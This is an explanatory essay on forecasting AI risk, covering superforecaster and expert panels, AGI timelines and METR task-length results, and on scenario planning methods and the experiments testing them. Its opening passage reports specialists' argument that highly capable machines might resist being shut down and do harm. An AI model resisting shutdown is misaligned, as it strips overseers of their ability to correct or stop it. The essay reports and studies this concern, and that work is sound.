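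The specialists' best argument is that the superforecasters' records cover the wrong kind of question, mainly political and economic events up to two years away. The past is a much better guide to such events than to machines more capable than people. Specialists argued that these machines might resist being shut down, could do harm in many ways and might need to succeed only once. Some doubters may also know too little about these arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, though this may be because worried people are more likely to study the subject.

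Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
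| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of risk to the extent that those estimates assume slow progress, but it is not evidence about whether capable AI would kill anyone.

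Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. Specialists tended to expect faster technological progress, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

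FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. There is therefore little reason to expect that giving more weight to the most accurate participants, as the Classical Model does, would consistently raise or lower the estimate of long-run risk.

The format of a question may matter more than who answers it. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the groups. Karger says researchers do not yet know how to ask for very small probabilities.

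### AI timelines in 2026

Panels can also forecast when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote rationales for their answers.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked panelists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if so, in which year this would happen. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

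In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both give a median chance of 80 per cent that AGI will arrive this century. If it does, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a 25 per cent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance on 2065 or earlier.

People who quote the date of 2050 often leave out the condition. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the experts' answers imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance only some years later. The question also depends on when most panelists agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it first exists.

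Superforecasters no longer expect AI to advance more slowly than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9 per cent. The questions are too different to compare directly, but superforecasters have also moved further over the past year. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI twice asked both groups to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A year of AI progress may have changed their minds more than four months of argument did in 2022.

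The panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR, which tests AI systems, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both medians.

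### Smaller panels on particular risks

Researchers have also asked panels about particular routes to harm. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with FRI, asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI took over much of AI research. They forecast how much progress would speed up and how that would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Unlike a single estimate of extinction risk, such forecasts can show whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about the consequences of those abilities. In groups this small, one or two unusual answers can noticeably change the result.

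A larger study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2025 asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. FRI reported that respondents thought recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts also predicted that AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

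## Scenario planning: preparing for several futures

The panels on AI risk gave numerical estimates for events that have never happened. Scenario planners mostly avoid such estimates. American military planners developed scenario planning after the Second World War because a new weapon took so long to build that the threat it was meant for could change before the weapon was ready.

The approach later spread through RAND to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Derbyshire credits Shell's scenarios with preparing it for the oil crises of the 1970s, when Shell cut capacity and its rivals were left with too much, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. One success is weak evidence, and Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that practitioners are less likely to write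 about their failures.

### From a list of forces to four stories

The standard method is called intuitive logics. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, divide it into eight stages. The transport authority in the tram example could use them to decide how large a depot to build:

1. The team agrees on the issue, here the size of the depot, and on how far ahead to look.
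2. It lists the driving forces, meaning anything in society, technology, the economy, politics or the environment that could affect the issue. Fuel prices, home working and the city's budget might all be on the list.
3. It groups related forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Each cluster leads to one outcome, such as the number of passengers, but the diagram does not yet show whether that number rises or falls.
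4. For each cluster, the team picks the two most extreme outcomes that it still finds plausible.
5. It ranks the clusters by their impact on the issue and by how uncertain their outcomes are, and keeps the top two.
6. It combines the two extremes of one cluster with the two extremes of the other, which gives four futures. If the clusters concern the opening date and passenger numbers, the line could open early and be busy, open early and be quiet, open late and be busy, or open late and be quiet.
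7. It adds details to each future.
8. It writes a story that explains how each future came about.

The organisation then tests its strategies against the four stories and may redesign any that do well in only one. Facilitators sometimes invite outsiders with unconventional views, whom practitioners call "remarkable people", to challenge the managers' assumptions.

### Where forecasts fail, and where scenarios do

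Wright and Goodwin (2009) argue in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that organisations should distrust forecasts when nobody can produce well-calibrated probabilities, or when nobody can check whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Both problems are common with rare or unprecedented events. A wide spread of possible outcomes is not enough reason for distrust. A casino, for example, cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the odds and can plan around them.

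People often misjudge such events because they frame the problem too narrowly. Scottish textile producers, for example, saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors when foreign firms were the greater threat. People may also have motives to ignore a risk. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an airline that armoured its cockpit doors would have paid a definite cost for a vague benefit, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that does not happen. Finally, people look for simple chains of causes, but rare events often result from many interacting causes. Wright and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a medieval scholar trying to forecast the aeroplane and the internet would need much of the knowledge required to invent them.

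Scenario planning helps counter managers' motives for denying a danger, because a danger is harder to deny once someone has written it into a story. But Wright and Goodwin argue that the other problems can recur in the workshop. Participants build scenarios from the assumptions they already hold, so interest rates, exchange rates and topics in the news keep appearing. They can also include only events that they can link to the present by a chain of causes, which excludes the meteor strike that employees of a British defence company sometimes proposed. Choosing two clusters narrows the range further, since a different pair might have led to four quite different futures.

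### Four remedies

Wright and Goodwin's first remedy is to challenge how the team frames the issue. The team can ask what it has left out and whether customers or competitors would see it differently. A more radical change is to work backwards from the organisation's objectives. Planners estimate the best and worst results they could get, then make both more extreme and ask whether anything could bring them about. They repeat this until they can't think of a plausible cause, and write down why.

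Suppose a London taxi firm gets more customers when the Underground is slow. Its records show that one Underground journey reliably takes 30 minutes. The firm asks whether the journey could take less than 20 minutes and concludes that it could not without new investment. It then asks whether the journey could take much longer, and realises that it could if staff began searching passengers' bags after a terrorist attack. There is no sign of this possibility in the records, and the firm finds it only by asking about extremes.

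The second remedy is to study what people want, because human needs change less than technology does. Wright and Goodwin suggested that if international air travel ended, managers would still need to meet colleagues abroad, so video conferencing would boom. Something close to this happened in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most international travel. Wright and Goodwin also recommended role-play, citing an experiment in which students who acted out six conflicts predicted the outcomes accurately. But motives are a loose guide, since a medieval scholar who knew that people wanted warmth and light could not have predicted power stations.

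Wright and Goodwin take from crisis management the idea of a separate list of shocks, such as sabotage, malicious rumours and natural disasters, that would call for different responses. A meteor strike would belong on this list. But an organisation cannot prepare for everything, and they found no research on how to weigh the costs of such preparation against its benefits.

Their last remedy is therefore to judge plans by three general qualities. A flexible plan can be scaled up or down, a diversified one gives the firm a different technology, production base or set of customers, and an insurable one lets the firm buy cover against extreme losses. All three cost money in years when nothing goes wrong. Wright and Goodwin illustrated their remedies with the taxi firm but did not test them.

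### Missing causes and blind spots

These weaknesses came up again in IJF's 2017 special issue, which Bolger and Wright introduced. In *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue that planners concentrate too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, in which one event sets off the next. They add his other three types of cause. In the tram example, hiring drivers is an efficient cause of the line's opening. A law that requires a safety certificate is a formal cause, a structure that permits or blocks action. A mayor's wish to open the line before an election is a final cause, the aim of someone with power. A material cause is about what a thing is made of and can bring sudden change, as when batteries become light enough for trams to run without overhead wires.

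These causes can block one another, since trained drivers are no use if the line fails its safety inspection. The same future can also come about in several ways, which is a problem for organisations that treat the first event in a scenario as an early warning. If the authority watches only for budget cuts as a sign of delay, it won't anticipate a delay caused by a strike.

Meissner, Brands and Wulf (2017), in *Quantifiying blind spots and weak signals in executive judgment*, start from the observation that organisations tend to listen to their own staff more than to outside experts. As Wright and colleagues describe the procedure, staff and outside experts both list factors that could affect the organisation and rate each for impact and uncertainty. A factor is a blind spot if staff rate it significantly lower than the outside experts do on both measures. It is a weak signal if few people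 mention it in the first round but most rate it highly in the second.

As in Delphi, a second round lets people respond to something only a few of them noticed. But a gap between the ratings shows only that the groups disagree. The outsiders may have spotted a real threat, or they may be alarmed by something the insiders understand better.

### Scoring plans against futures

Managers often compare strategies with scenarios by putting ticks and crosses in a grid. Goodwin and Wright (2001), in *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning*, warn that such informal comparisons can lead managers to choose an inferior strategy. They propose a more formal method, in which planners score each strategy on each objective, such as cost or reliability, and weight the objectives by importance to get one overall score for each strategy in each scenario.

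In this invented example, the transport authority has three options. The expandable depot is small but comes with the right to buy the land next door. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Option | Early, busy | Early, quiet | Late, busy | Late, quiet | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large depot | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Small depot | 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Expandable depot | 70 | 55 | 60 | 45 | 57.5 | 45 |

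The large depot has the best average score, but it does very badly if the line opens late and few people use it. The expandable depot is not the best choice in any future, but its worst score is higher than the worst score of either other depot. Its maximum regret, the most it falls short of the best choice in any one future, is also the smallest at 30 points, compared with 50 for the large depot and 60 for the small one.

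The scores may be less reliable than they seem. Wright and colleagues report that planners who applied the method had trouble with its assumption that an objective has the same importance in every scenario. Saving money, for instance, may matter more in a scenario where the city is short of it.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

The averages in the table treat the four futures as equally likely. Many scenario planners would object that nobody can know this. Derbyshire defends their position with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who thought that probabilities suited situations that recur. Some decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody faces the same choice again. For example, a country that builds a new weapon prompts its enemies to respond.

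Probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent, which requires a complete list of outcomes. Anyone who thinks of a new outcome has to take probability away from the others. Shackle proposed that people instead ask how surprised they would be by each outcome. An official might be unsurprised if the tram line opened early, opened late or never opened. If she then thinks of a fourth possibility, she doesn't have to change her first three judgments.

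Wright and Goodwin also point out that a detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. That is a good reason not to assign a probability to the scenario itself, but planners could still assign one to the broad future it illustrates. Other schools of scenario planning use probabilities to identify the most likely futures.

The depot example shows why likelihoods are hard to avoid. Compared with the large depot, the expandable one scores 30 points lower if the line opens early and is busy, and 35 points higher if it opens late and is quiet. Which depot is better depends on how likely those futures are. If the other three futures are equally likely, the large depot has the highest average score as long as the chance of "late, quiet" is below 30 per cent. The authority therefore only has to judge whether that chance is above or below 30 per cent, not estimate it precisely.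 It could still reject the large depot on other grounds, for example if a score of 10 meant bankruptcy.

If planners don't state how likely each scenario is, readers may infer it from the story. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The whole chain has only a 33 per cent chance, but each added cause can make the story more convincing. People judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine how it would happen, a tendency psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

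It is also unclear whether people distinguish plausibility from probability. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They asked some for "probable" high and low values at a future date, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the gap between high and low averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For deaths, the "probable" and "plausible" ranges did not differ significantly, but the "surprising" ranges were again wider.

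The researchers recommend that planners ask for surprising outcomes. This would widen the range, but people can be expected to give extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones, and the experiment did not test whether the wider ranges were better calibrated. The results do weaken the claim that planners can avoid thinking about probability by using the word "plausible".

### Tests of forecasts

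In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had created the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units a week, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

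Students without scenarios missed by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those who read mild scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strong ones. Forecasting software missed by only 10.7. Students were overconfident with or without scenarios, and nearly all their answers implied that demand varied much less than it did.

Students in every group gave too much weight to the latest week, and scenarios made this worse. On the less noisy graphs, when the latest figure was 10 units further above the average, forecasts rose by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them. The researchers think students focused on the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the opposing one. The students still rated the scenarios as useful for forecasting, giving them average scores above 4 out of 5.

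The test was hard for scenarios because the stories were unrelated to demand, so readers would have done best to ignore them. The task was also to forecast one week ahead from a stable history, where statistical methods do well and few people would use scenario planning.

Earlier studies of how scenarios affect forecasting had mixed results. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol found that scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate, and Önkal and colleagues also found a rise in confidence in a 2013 experiment. Other researchers have reported less overconfidence when people write their own scenarios, which is closer to what happens in a workshop.

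Seeing one scenario can also affect how people judge another. In two experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications*, asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. Logically, the opposite scenario should have made no difference, since sales in a boom do not depend on whether the forecaster has also read about a slump.

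### Tests of decisions

The 68 students also had to divide a production capacity of 750 units among the six products. The best possible plan would have sold 696 units on average. Plans by students without scenarios would have sold 665, compared with 628 for those given mild scenarios and 643 for those given strong ones. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and made every plan use the full capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the scenarios led to worse plans by making the students' forecasts worse.

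The experiment did not test whether decision-makers had considered the futures that could make their choice a bad one. This matters more for an authority choosing a depot than for a production order, which depends directly on a forecast of demand.

In a 1989 study, Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that sought consensus with groups in which some members had to attack a proposal or argue for a rival one. By the participants' own ratings, the adversarial methods produced better decisions and more effective questioning of assumptions.

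Even a good discussion may not lead to action. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior members of several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them. Months after the workshop, there was little or no evidence that anyone had followed up.
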